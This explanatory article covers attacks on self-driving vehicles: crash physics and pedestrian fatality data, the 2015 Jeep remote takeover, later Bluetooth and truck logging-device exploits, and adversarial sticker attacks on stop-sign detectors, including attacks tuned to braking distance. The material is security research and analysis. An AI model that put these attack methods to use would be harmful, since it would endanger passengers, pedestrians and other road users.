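# Why attacks on self-driving vehicles are safety-critical: weight, speed and public roads

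## How weight, speed and the public road raise the stakes

Driving AI is software that perceives the road, plans a path and controls a vehicle, wholly or partly in place of a driver. Carmakers build it into ordinary cars to help drivers stay in their lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. Other companies use it to run taxis and trucks without a driver. An attack on driving AI is a deliberate attempt to make a vehicle behave in a way its operator does not intend. Accidental faults, such as software bugs or dirty sensors, can cause the same crashes, but they occur by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the place and time.

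The usual vocabulary for driving AI comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, known as driver support or driver assistance, the software steers, controls the speed or does both, while a human driver watches the road throughout. SAE International's summary chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), states that you are driving at these levels "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". At Level 3, the person may look away but has to take over when the system asks. Driverless operation begins at Level 4, where nobody has to take over but the vehicle can only operate under set conditions, such as within one city. Level 5 would have no such limits.

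Driverless vehicles now include heavy trucks. Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, reported in October that autonomous trucks share Texas roads with ordinary traffic, and that some have no backup driver. The engineering firm Roush aims to be building trucks with driving AI from the company Aurora at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Their central requirement, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A system that drives well on average would meet much of that requirement but could still cope badly with an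 attacker, who looks for the situation in which the software does worst.

### Two routes of attack

Most driving AI works in stages. Perception turns the data from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a list of objects, lanes and signals. Localisation works out where the vehicle is, and prediction estimates where everything else is going. Planning then chooses a path, and the controls follow it.

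A perception attack changes the output of the sensors or recognition models without breaking into the vehicle's computers. The attacker alters something in the world, such as the look of a sign or the light that reaches a sensor, and the software misinterprets it. In a remote takeover, the attacker sends commands to the vehicle's controls through its network connections, so even accurate perception doesn't prevent the attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes much the same distinction in tests on physical vehicle hardware, separating manipulated inputs from hijacked controls or disrupted timing. A perception attack usually needs someone or something near the road and affects the vehicles that pass, while a remote takeover can come from far away and affect many vehicles at once if they share the same weakness.

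An attack that fools a sensor has a physical effect only if the resulting error passes from perception and localisation through planning to control. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) maps this path and the conditions under which an error gets through. Errors often do not get through, and *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers, gives two reasons. The object that the detector misses may still be too far away to matter for emergency braking, and the software that tracks objects over time can compensate for a few missed frames.

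Researchers therefore need two measures. Component-level success, measured frame by frame, is how often an attack fools one part of the vehicle, such as a sign detector. The system-level effect is what the whole vehicle then does, such as running a stop line or hitting someone. The best evidence on system-level effects comes from closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what it senses next, as they do on a road.

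Shen and colleagues also found attacks that aim to cause a traffic violation rather than a crash, and others that strand the vehicle by making it perceive an obstacle or a red light that is not there. How much harm any of these attacks could do depends first on the vehicle's mass and speed.

### Energy and braking distance

A moving vehicle has a kinetic energy of half its mass times the square of its speed:

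E = ½mv²

A 2,000 kg car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) has about 190 kilojoules of kinetic energy. An object dropped from ten metres lands at roughly the same speed. A 36-tonne truck, about the usual US limit for a loaded semi-trailer, has about 15 megajoules at 105 km/h, some 80 times as much as the car. The truck is 18 times as heavy, and its speed, 2.1 times the car's, contributes a further factor of 4.4 because kinetic energy increases with the square of speed.

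To stop, the brakes have to take all of this energy out of the vehicle. The braking distance, from the start of braking to standstill, follows from setting the work of the brakes equal to the kinetic energy. With a steady deceleration *a*, the braking force is *ma*, so *mad* = ½*mv*², and the mass cancels:

d = v²/2a

Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², the car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 61 metres from 105 km/h. Loaded trucks generally brake less sharply, and at an assumed 5 m/s² the truck needs 85 metres to stop from 105 km/h. These distances exclude any travel before the brakes come on, which adds 14 metres for every second of delay at 50 km/h and 29 metres at 105 km/h.

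If an obstacle is closer than the braking distance, the vehicle hits it at a speed of √(v² − 2as), where *v* is the initial speed, *a* is the deceleration and *s* is the distance braked before impact. A braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the second half of its braking distance, so a car that started at 50 km/h is still travelling at about 35 km/h at the halfway point.

### Impact speed and the risk of death

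A pedestrian's chance of surviving a collision falls steeply as impact speed rises. The broadest estimate comes from *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 20 studies, 15 of which covered deaths. Those 15 included 36,138 pedestrians from six countries, all hit by the front of a motor vehicle. Each extra kilometre per hour raised the odds of death by 11% on average. The pooled risk of death was 5% at 30 km/h, 10% at 37, 50% at 59, 75% at 69 and 90% at 80.

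The curve has known weaknesses. Hussain and colleagues found signs of publication bias. They also found somewhat lower odds ratios in studies since 2010, which they attributed to better vehicle fronts and emergency care. One Japanese study supplied 32,614 of the pedestrians, but leaving it out changed little. The most serious dispute is over sampling, because crash investigators tend to collect severe cases, so a raw sample contains too many deaths. Only five of the 20 studies corrected for this by weighting their cases against official fatality rates. When the team kept only those five, the odds ratio for death fell slightly, from 1.107 to 1.094.

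That check does not rule out risks that are too high at every speed, even if the odds ratio is stable. The odds ratio measures how steeply the curve climbs, and an excess of deaths in the sample mainly shifts this kind of curve towards lower speeds without changing its steepness. Hussain and colleagues reply that the weights are doubtful too, since national statistics do not record the impact speeds at which people died.

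US data give a second estimate. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, analysed 422 people aged 15 or older whom cars and light trucks had hit in six cities between 1994 and 1998. Nearly 16% of the sample had died, against 8% of comparable pedestrians nationally, so Tefft weighted the cases to correct for the difference. The final figures are in Tefft's 2013 journal article of the same title. The risk of severe injury (grade 4 or higher on a six-grade medical scale) or death reaches 10% at an impact speed of 28 km/h, 50% at 53 km/h and 90% at 77 km/h. A 70-year-old runs about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit 19 km/h faster.

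A newer US curve, from *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024), gives a lower risk of death at city speeds. It is again based on weighted data, from 202 crashes between 2015 and 2022.

| Risk of death | Hussain and colleagues | Tefft (2013) | Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 km/h | 39 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 50% | 59 km/h | 65 km/h | 68 km/h |
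| 75% | 69 km/h | 77 km/h | 77 km/h |
| 90% | 80 km/h | 88 km/h | 86 km/h |

At 50 km/h the estimates differ widely, from 29% in the pooled analysis to 10% in the newest one. The newest sample is small, and both US studies leave out younger children. But both corrected for the excess of severe cases, and both came out below the pooled curve, so 29% is better read as the upper part of a plausible range than as its middle. The risk of serious injury is higher. Monfort and Mueller put a pedestrian's chance of at least a serious injury at 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h.

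### Vehicle weight and bonnet height

The truck's 80-fold energy does not make it 80 times as deadly to one pedestrian. If a 75 kg person moves off at the same speed as the vehicle that hit them, that speed is 95% of the impact speed for a 1,500 kg car, 98% for a 3,000 kg pickup and nearly 100% for the 36-tonne truck. At the same impact speed, the three collisions are therefore almost the same for the person hit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, likewise says in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) that weight plays no major role, because even a small car vastly outweighs a person.

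The shape of a vehicle's front affects how badly it injures a pedestrian. Monfort and Mueller compared the median car in their sample, with a bonnet edge 75 cm above the ground, with the median pickup, at 109 cm. As speed rose from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rose from 9% to 52% for the car and from 11% to 91% for the pickup. The risk of death was also higher for the pickup, but that difference was not statistically significant. Mueller and Jermakian (2026), in *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing*, suggest a likely mechanism based on crashes in Michigan. Vehicles with high bonnets commonly injure the head and torso with the grille, headlights and bonnet edge, while lower vehicles mostly injure the head with the bonnet surface and windscreen.

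*Do sports utility vehicles (SUVs) and light truck vehicles (LTVs) cause more severe injuries* (Robinson, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) pooled 24 studies, most of them not adjusted for other differences between crashes. It found that the odds of death were 44% higher when someone was hit by an SUV or light truck rather than a car, and 82% higher for children. *Do Sports Utility Vehicles (SUVs) Cause More Severe Injuries to Pedestrians* (Goodman, Edwards and Laverty, 2025) studied 359,003 pedestrians and cyclists injured in Britain. For adults, the odds of death were 38% higher with cars of 2,050 kg or more than with cars under 1,550 kg, and for children under ten they were 3.75 times as high. These results do not necessarily contradict IIHS on weight, because tall cars showed a similar pattern and the study tested weight and height in separate models. Heavy cars tend to be tall, so the data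 cannot show which of the two does the harm, though the mechanics suggest that height is the more likely cause.

A vehicle's weight matters to people in other vehicles. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) reports that an extra 500 pounds (227 kg) on an already heavy pickup prevented about one death among its own drivers per million registered vehicles a year and added seven among drivers of the cars it hit. The effect is much larger with a loaded truck. Suppose one runs into a stationary 2,000 kg car at 105 km/h and the two move on together. The car reaches about 99 km/h almost at once, while the truck slows by less than 6 km/h and keeps about 90% of its kinetic energy, so it can go on to hit other vehicles. An attack on a driverless truck on a motorway can therefore harm many more people than the same attack on a taxi in a city street.

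### What one second of delay does

The formulas and the risk curve show how a small disturbance can lead to physical injury. Take a car travelling at 50 km/h whose driving AI detects a pedestrian 14 metres ahead. If the car brakes immediately at 7 m/s², it stops just short of the pedestrian. If an attack delays braking by one second, for example by making the recognition model miss the pedestrian in several consecutive frames, the car travels 13.9 metres in that second and reaches the pedestrian at almost full speed. The risk of death is then 29% on the curve by Hussain and colleagues. Tefft's figures imply a little over 20%, and those of Monfort and Mueller about 10%.

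After a half-second delay, the car has seven metres left to brake and hits at 35 km/h, where the pooled curve gives a risk between 5% and 10%. After a quarter-second delay, it hits at about 24 km/h. The second half-second of delay adds far more risk than the first, so how long an attack can fool a detector matters as much as whether it can do so at all.

Human drivers often need a second or more to react, so many would hit the pedestrian in this example even without an attack. A one-second delay makes a self-driving vehicle react about as slowly as an ordinary driver. Attacks that hide an obstacle altogether, or make a vehicle steer or accelerate towards someone, are much more dangerous.

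### What the public road adds

Shen and colleagues justify the special attention to driving by noting that the vehicles "are heavy, fast-moving, and operate in public spaces". The public setting deserves as much attention as the weight and speed. SAE International defines "on-road" as publicly accessible roadways that serve all road users, including cyclists and pedestrians. Passengers in a driverless taxi have at least chosen to get in, but a cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to the risk, may not know that the vehicle has no driver, and cannot update its software or choose a safer model.

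The openness of public roads also helps attackers. Anyone can reach the signs, lane markings and parked objects that the software relies on, and a company cannot lock them away as it can its servers. Engineers rate attack feasibility, or how easy an attack is, by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. For a perception attack, access can be as simple as standing on the pavement, though the skill and knowledge may still be hard to come by.

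A vehicle may crash within a second or two of its first wrong reading, and the resulting injury cannot be undone. By contrast, a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment days later, and an administrator can restore a deleted file. Controllability, the likelihood that a driver or another road user can avert the harm once a vehicle misbehaves, is therefore a separate question from how bad the harm would be. With driver assistance, a person might brake if they are watching and notice in time. In driverless operation, averting the harm depends on other people on the road or on independent safety systems in the vehicle.

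Finally, no state of a vehicle is always safe. Operators can usually switch off an office computer under attack and lose only working time. When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Stopping is the sensible default because it removes the vehicle's own kinetic energy, but it does not remove that of a truck approaching from behind. A car that halts on a motorway, on a railway crossing or across the entrance of a fire station creates a new danger, which attackers can exploit by triggering the safety response itself.

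### How other targets compare

Shen and colleagues compared driving only with drones and speech recognition, so a wider comparison with other kinds of computing has to be based on how harm occurs in each field.

An attack on a chatbot produces text or an image, and usually a person has to believe it or act on it before anyone is physically harmed. That step gives some protection, but false medical advice can still kill, and so can accurate instructions given to someone who wants to hurt people. The protection is weaker when a chatbot can make purchases or operate equipment by itself. Face recognition also tends to work through other people's decisions. A false match may lead police to arrest an innocent person, which is a serious wrong, but officers and courts have hours or days to notice the mistake. Attacks on office computers mostly cause losses of money, data and time, which good backups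 limit, but they can endanger lives when they hit something like a hospital's admissions system. The worst attacks in all of these fields can do grave harm, but in driving even an ordinary successful attack can put a person in the path of a moving vehicle with no human decision in between.

The stakes are as high or higher in other fields. A 70-tonne airliner landing at 250 km/h carries about 170 megajoules, 11 times as much as the loaded truck, with perhaps 150 people on board, and it cannot stop in mid-air. But airports keep the public off runways, two trained pilots sit in the cockpit, and controllers watch the traffic. At cruising height, a crew often has minutes to deal with a fault. An insulin pump or a pacemaker has hardly any energy but can still kill its user. Each device endangers only one patient, who agreed to the treatment, though an implant that keeps someone alive also cannot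 be safely switched off.

Power grids are the clearest case of higher stakes than a single car. A power failure does harm more slowly than a collision, over hours as backup generators run dry and homes grow cold, but one attack can affect millions of people, including those on ventilators at home. A fleet of driverless vehicles that all run the same software comes closer to that scale than one car does, because it is open to common-cause failure, in which one cause makes many vehicles fail at once.

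## Remote takeover: the Jeep Cherokee of 2015 and heavy trucks since

In July 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over parts of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist drove it on a motorway near St Louis. The case led to a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had some driver-assistance features, but no AI was driving it. The attack therefore shows what someone can do to the machinery that a driving AI depends on, without having to fool any AI.

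Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, trace this kind of research to 2010, when teams from two US universities sent false messages over a car's internal network and interfered with its engine and brakes. Critics replied that anyone with that much access could simply cut a cable. A year later the same teams got in wirelessly, but they did not name the car or document the attack in detail. Miller and Valasek then took control of functions in a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a cable, and carmakers again objected that the attackers had to be inside the car. Miller and Valasek answered that objection by attacking the Jeep remotely.

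### From the radio to the brakes

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control functions such as the engine, the brakes and the power steering. They exchange messages over a shared internal network. Engineers designed this kind of network in the 1980s for a closed system, and a computer on it will generally act on any correctly formed message without checking who sent it. That works as long as outsiders cannot reach the network.

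Attackers could get into the Jeep through its entertainment unit, which combined the radio and navigation with a mobile data connection. The unit was also linked to both of the car's internal networks, one of which carried the messages for the brakes, engine and steering. The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a warning issued jointly with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states that an attacker could reach the unit from anywhere on the mobile carrier's nationwide network. Over Wi-Fi, the range was about 30 metres. A separate chip handled the unit's messages to the internal networks and was the only remaining barrier between the unit and the brakes. The researchers had to take over that chip too before they could control the car.

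The Jeep's driver-assistance features gave Valasek and Miller more to control. A computer can turn a steering wheel only if the car has a motor to turn it and accepts electronic steering commands. The Jeep met both conditions so that it could park itself and stay in its lane. Valasek and Miller believe such features make driving safer overall, but they note that attackers can use them.

### What worked at which speed

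According to the FBI, the researchers could operate the door locks, turn signals, rev counter, radio, heating and satellite navigation at any speed. They could also shut down the engine, disable the brakes and steer, but only at 5 to 10 mph (8 to 16 km/h). PBS News Hour reported that the steering attack worked only in reverse.

The speed limit came from the car's own design. The most powerful commands were diagnostic ones, which mechanics use in a workshop, and most of the car's computers ignore these above about 10 mph. The Jeep had a second safeguard. When the researchers sent false braking commands, these contradicted the messages from the real collision-prevention system, and the car turned collision prevention off. The Prius had obeyed the false commands. The Jeep's parking assistance also turned off when it received contradictory messages. The researchers' way around this relied on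 diagnostic commands, so it too worked only at low speed.

Andy Greenberg, a writer for *Wired*, was driving the Jeep on the motorway. He had agreed to take part but did not know what the researchers would do. He told PBS News Hour that they began with the radio and the windscreen wipers and then cut the transmission. The Jeep lost drive on a stretch of road with no hard shoulder, and the researchers had not known the shoulder was missing. Fortune (2015) identified the road as Interstate 64 and reported that a semi-trailer bore down on the slowing car. Nobody was hurt. The FBI's list does not mention the transmission being cut, which was the most dangerous thing that happened at speed.

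Greenberg could still steer and brake, and the main danger came from the vehicles behind, whose drivers had not agreed to an experiment. Hackett (2015) argued in *Wired Jeep hack* that the team could have used a test track or an empty car park, and Greenberg conceded on PBS that a closed course might have been better. In a separate test, the researchers disabled the brakes as Greenberg was parking in front of a ditch.

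A year later Miller and Valasek got past the speed limit on their attacks. Fowler (2016), in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, described a video in which the same Jeep turned so sharply at speed that it left skid marks, and another turn put it in a ditch beside a cornfield. They could also make it accelerate or brake hard. But SecurityWeek reported that this time they had physical access to the car. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, said its 2015 fixes would have prevented anyone from doing this remotely, but the researchers disputed that.

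| Test | Access | Speed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Remote | Any | Locks, turn signals, rev counter, radio, heating, navigation |
| 2015 | Remote | Motorway | Loss of drive |
| 2015 | Remote | 8–16 km/h | Engine shutdown, loss of brakes, steering (in reverse) |
| 2016 | Physical | High | Sharp steering, acceleration, hard braking |

The researchers had therefore shown remote access and dangerous control at speed, but never both in the same test. The two would plausibly have worked together on a Jeep without the 2015 fixes, since both attacks ended by sending false messages on the same internal network.

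### The recall

Miller and Valasek had told Fiat Chrysler about the first weakness in October 2014. The company released a software update on 16 July 2015, five days before *Wired* published Greenberg's article, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or have a dealer do it. On 22 July the mobile carrier blocked the long-range connection. Fiat Chrysler filed the recall the next day.

The company did not accept that the car had a defect. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), it called the recall a precaution and maintained that the attack required expert knowledge, a long time and physical access to a vehicle. The last point is misleading, because the researchers needed a Jeep of their own to develop the attack but did not need to touch the car they attacked. NHTSA took the risk more seriously, for reasons set out in the FBI's warning: the flaw gave access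 to critical controls, it affected a huge number of vehicles, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, listed serious or fatal injury among the possible consequences.

There is no sign that anyone used the flaw to cause harm. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the regulator's inquiry, covers 1,424,519 vehicles and records no crashes or injuries. Owners and the company supplied 30 reports of suspected hacking, 26 of them after the *Wired* article. Most involved features such as the radio or air conditioning, but three involved stalled engines and one involved sudden acceleration. NHTSA could not confirm that hacking caused any of these problems.

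Updating the vehicles took much longer than blocking the connection. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about a quarter of them still lacked the update in spring 2016, falling to a little over 1% by July 2017. In the meantime, owners without the update relied mainly on the carrier's block.

### When software already steers

The Jeep was best protected by rejecting the most dangerous commands at speed. A driverless vehicle cannot do the same, because its driving computer must be able to steer it at 105 km/h. Its designers instead have to ensure that each command comes from that computer, for example by attaching a cryptographic code that an attacker cannot forge. This helps only while the driving computer itself is secure.

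The Jeep's second safeguard, turning off a feature when its messages contradict each other, is no better suited to a driverless vehicle. It is sensible when a person is holding the wheel, but turning off the steering or the brakes when nobody is driving creates a new emergency. Greenberg could guide the Jeep to a halt when it lost drive, whereas a driverless vehicle needs a second, independent system that can stop it and does not share the weakness that let the attacker in.

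A driverless fleet also depends on its mobile connection, which operators use to send updates and to help vehicles that get stuck. The carrier could close the Jeep's open connection without affecting how anyone drove, but cutting off a driverless fleet during an attack might strand it.

The same connection makes software fixes much faster. In August 2015, after other researchers had found ways to take control of a Tesla Model S, Tesla sent the cars a fix over the air, and reports at the time said the whole fleet had it overnight. Driverless operators can also inspect their vehicles daily, which Fiat Chrysler could not do with a million cars parked at their owners' homes. A driverless vehicle may therefore be easier or harder to take over than the Jeep was, depending on its design. But a successful attack would give the attacker more control and leave the people nearby with less protection.

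### Findings from 2025

Attackers can still get into cars through the entertainment unit. In July 2025 the security company PCA Cyber Security disclosed PerfektBlue, four flaws in Bluetooth software that many carmakers use. An attacker within Bluetooth range could run their own code on a car's entertainment unit, with at most one action by the user. The company demonstrated this on units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. The software's supplier had sent out patches in September 2024. Code running on the unit could expose the car's location, cabin conversations and stored contacts. The demonstrations did not extend to the brakes or steering. An attacker would have to get from the entertainment unit to the driving controls, as Miller and Valasek did in the Jeep, and newer cars often have a gateway that filters messages between the two.

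In April 2025, researchers from the same company broke into a 2020 Nissan Leaf over Bluetooth and then operated it over the internet, including its locks, wipers, mirrors and steering wheel. They reported that they could do this while the car was moving. This attack is stronger evidence than PerfektBlue because it included control of the steering. The claim that such an attack could cause a crash at motorway speed is still an inference.

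### Logging devices in heavy trucks

Trucks have a weakness of their own, partly because of a safety rule. Since December 2017, most US truck drivers who have to record their working hours have used an electronic logging device, which is meant to prevent crashes caused by tiredness. Many of these devices plug into the truck's diagnostic socket and connect wirelessly to the driver's phone. To collect the required engine data, they must also be able to send messages over the truck's internal network. *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security* (Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily, 2024) points out that an older truck may have no wireless connection and the device alone cannot control a truck, but connecting the two lets an attacker reach the truck wirelessly and control it.

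The team examined one widely sold device and found that an attacker nearby could send commands through it or replace its software. They tested the attack on an empty airfield with a medium-weight truck moving at about 20 mph (32 km/h). They replaced the device's software in 14 seconds from a car driving alongside, and about 20 seconds later the truck began to slow down because they had chosen a command that reduced engine power. The same type of command can also increase engine power, and the paper describes a scenario in which a truck on a motorway speeds up just as its driver tries to slow down. The team did not test that scenario or take over the steering or brakes.

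They also designed a worm, a program that copies itself between devices. In the fastest test, it spread between two development boards with similar hardware in under 30 seconds. In a full truck park, the boards could connect from about 37 metres apart. The team never released the worm onto real logging devices, so its spread through a fleet is a projection from a small test.

Two features of the industry make that projection more plausible. First, heavy trucks share a common standard for internal messages, so commands that work on one make are more likely to work on another. Carmakers each use their own messages, and Valasek and Miller had spent a year working out the ones for the Ford and the Toyota. Second, about 880 logging devices were registered, but Jepson and colleagues found only a few tens of distinct models, because many sellers put their own name on the same hardware.

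Truck makers began adding gateways in the late 2010s to block suspicious messages, although other researchers have found ways past some of them. A driver can also stop this attack by unplugging the logging device. A driverless truck may not need a logging device, since it has no driver's hours to record, but it will have other wireless connections and nobody in the cab to disconnect them.

### Driverless freight and the people outside the truck

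Driverless freight is growing from a small base. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reported that Aurora's vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June and that the freight company Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. A competitor, Kodiak, still has a safety observer on board between Dallas and Houston. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), Kodiak's trucks complete the route without the observer taking control, and the company plans to remove the observer by the end of the year. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had also started a service in Texas.

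These distances are far too short to show how often driverless trucks kill people. In the United States, large trucks are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles, so an average human driver would very probably cover 440,000 miles without one. The figures are even less useful for judging the risk of attacks, because an operator's trucks can drive millions of miles without incident while they have a security flaw that nobody has tried to use.

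Crashes involving large trucks kill more than 5,000 people a year in the United States. More than four in five of those killed are outside the truck, mainly because the truck is much heavier than whatever it hits. Most of them are in cars, and others are on foot or on bicycles. If the truck has no one on board, everyone at risk is outside it.

### Why not simply drive the vehicle?

Someone who wants to kill people with a vehicle does not need to hack one. In Nice in 2016, a man drove a 19-tonne truck into a crowd and killed 86 people. On New Year's Day 2025, a driver in a pickup killed 14 in New Orleans. Such attacks require at most a vehicle and a driving licence. Nobody is publicly known to have died in a remote takeover. Miller and Valasek told Fowler that their work had taken a lot of time and effort and that the average person did not need to worry about it.

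An attacker in the cab can also aim better than a remote one, because they can see the crowd and correct the steering. Miller and Valasek did not know that the road had no hard shoulder. An ordinary fatal truck crash kills one or two people, so a remote attacker would have to cause dozens of such crashes on open motorways to match the death toll in Nice.

A remote attacker could act from a distance, stay anonymous and take over many vehicles at once, none of which a driver can do. The evidence for distance is good, since the researchers controlled the Jeep from miles away and could have reached it from anywhere on the carrier's network. People who ram crowds usually die or end up in prison, whereas a remote attacker takes less personal risk. The method could therefore appeal to criminals who want a ransom or to a hostile government.

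The attacker is not at the scene but may not stay anonymous, because mobile networks and vehicle computers keep records that investigators can follow. No attack of this kind has been confirmed, so it is unknown how often investigators would identify the attacker.

The most serious concern is that an attacker could take over many vehicles at once, but so far the evidence for this comes from separate cases. Valasek and Miller estimated that their attack could work on hundreds of thousands of vehicles, but they took over one at a time. In 2024 other researchers found a flaw in a Kia website that affected a huge number of the company's internet-connected cars. It let them locate, unlock and start the cars, but gave them no control over driving. The truck worm spread by itself, but only between development boards. No published test has taken control of a large number of vehicles at dangerous speeds.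 A fleet of driverless trucks with the same software would make such an attack more feasible, because a single flaw could affect every truck's steering and brakes.

Driving AI may also make ramming harder. The truck attack on a Berlin Christmas market in 2016 killed 12 people at the time, and German media reported that the truck's automatic emergency braking had stopped it after 70 to 80 metres. As more vehicles stop automatically to avoid hitting people, attackers will have more reason to target the software that stops them. For now, the record of deaths clearly supports the objection for attacks by one person using one vehicle. The reason to worry about remote takeover is that an attacker might take over many vehicles at once. Researchers have good reason to think this is possible but have not demonstrated it.

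## Stickers on stop signs: when a fooled detector does not mean a crash

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and showed pictures of it to an image model. The model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all of the lab photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The team presented the work at a major computer vision conference in 2018, and it became the standard example of how someone might attack a self-driving car. Later tests on whole vehicles gave much less alarming results.

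### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

The experiment did not use a self-driving car. Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers, models that assign a single label to a picture, and filmed the sign with a smartphone fixed to an ordinary car driving towards it at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). They cropped the images by hand so that the sign filled the picture, and gave the classifier every tenth frame. The perfect score in the lab comes from 15 photographs taken at different distances and angles. A second set of stickers, which looked more like graffiti, fooled the classifier from two thirds of those positions.

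The team had good reasons to choose road signs. A sign's plain surface makes changes hard to hide, and a moving car's camera sees it from changing distances and angles, so an attack that works on a sign is likely to be robust. Signs also matter for safety, and anyone can reach them.

*Wired*, *Fortune* and Ars Technica quickly picked up the idea in August and September 2017, with headlines about confusing or tricking self-driving cars. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) describes attacks on several kinds of object but concentrates on the stop sign, because earlier papers had used it and the results would be easier to compare.

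The first technical objection came within months. A car's camera shows a whole street, so the software needs a detector, a model that finds objects in a scene as well as labelling them. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiment. Both found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that the experiment's close cropping had removed most of the variation in size and position that would spoil the pattern on a road. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector.

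Much of the original team soon attacked a detector. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), they designed new stickers that made the YOLO v2 detector miss the stop sign in 85% of the frames in the lab and 63.5% outdoors. They left open whether the attack would work on a real self-driving car.

### Why the simulated car still stopped

For the next five years, researchers kept measuring attacks of this kind frame by frame. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, were the first to test how the best-known stop-sign attacks affect the whole vehicle. They chose the most effective published attacks on four detectors, for a total of five attack-detector pairs.

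The team printed full-size stickered signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from distances of 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector recognised the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then ran a closed-loop test in a driving simulator, where a virtual car approached a stop sign and the simulator discarded detections at random to match the measured rates. The rest of the software was realistic and included a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot.

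The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), with ten runs per setting, and never crossed the stop line. Yet the most successful attack had fooled its detector, YOLO v2, in 71.2% of frames. The other four attacks had success rates between 5% and 53%.

An attack can fool a detector without causing a crash if the detector still recognises the sign while the car has room to stop. At 30 mph the car has a braking distance of about 15 metres, so an attack has to hide the sign until the car is closer than that. Under one attack on the detector YOLO v3, the detector still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, compared with 100% for an ordinary sign.

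The tracker compensated for the few remaining misses. With the settings used in Apollo, a tracker registers an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If the detector misses 9.6% of frames at random, the chance that it misses any given six frames in a row is less than one in a million. The car's software had registered the sign well before the car had to brake.

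The figure of 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest, from 20 to 45 metres, YOLO v2 could not recognise an ordinary stop sign either. The average counts the attack as fully successful in those bands, even though the detector would have missed the sign anyway. In the four nearer bands, the attack's average success was only 35%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector recognised the stickered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The stickers reduced recognition only in the last ten metres, where a car at any of the three speeds can no longer stop in time.

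The absence of violations depends on hard braking, at about 6 m/s². In a further test at 35 mph, the car braked at 3.4 m/s², and a published attack on the newer detector YOLO v5 made it cross the line in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Gentler braking lengthens the braking distance from about 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the sign looks smaller and the attack works better.

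### An attack designed around the whole vehicle

Wang and colleagues then used their findings to improve the attacks. Earlier designers had treated all apparent sizes of the sign as equally common, although the sign looks small for most of a car's approach. They had also spent effort on close range, where it is too late to brake. The new attacks concentrated on the distances at which the car decides whether to stop.

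The share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from zero to about 70% on average:

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The gaps are settings that the team excluded because the car did not reliably stop even for an ordinary sign. This seems to conflict with an earlier table in the paper, which lists no violations for ordinary signs at any of the three speeds. The problem does not affect the main comparison, but it shows how close the older detectors were to failing without any attack.

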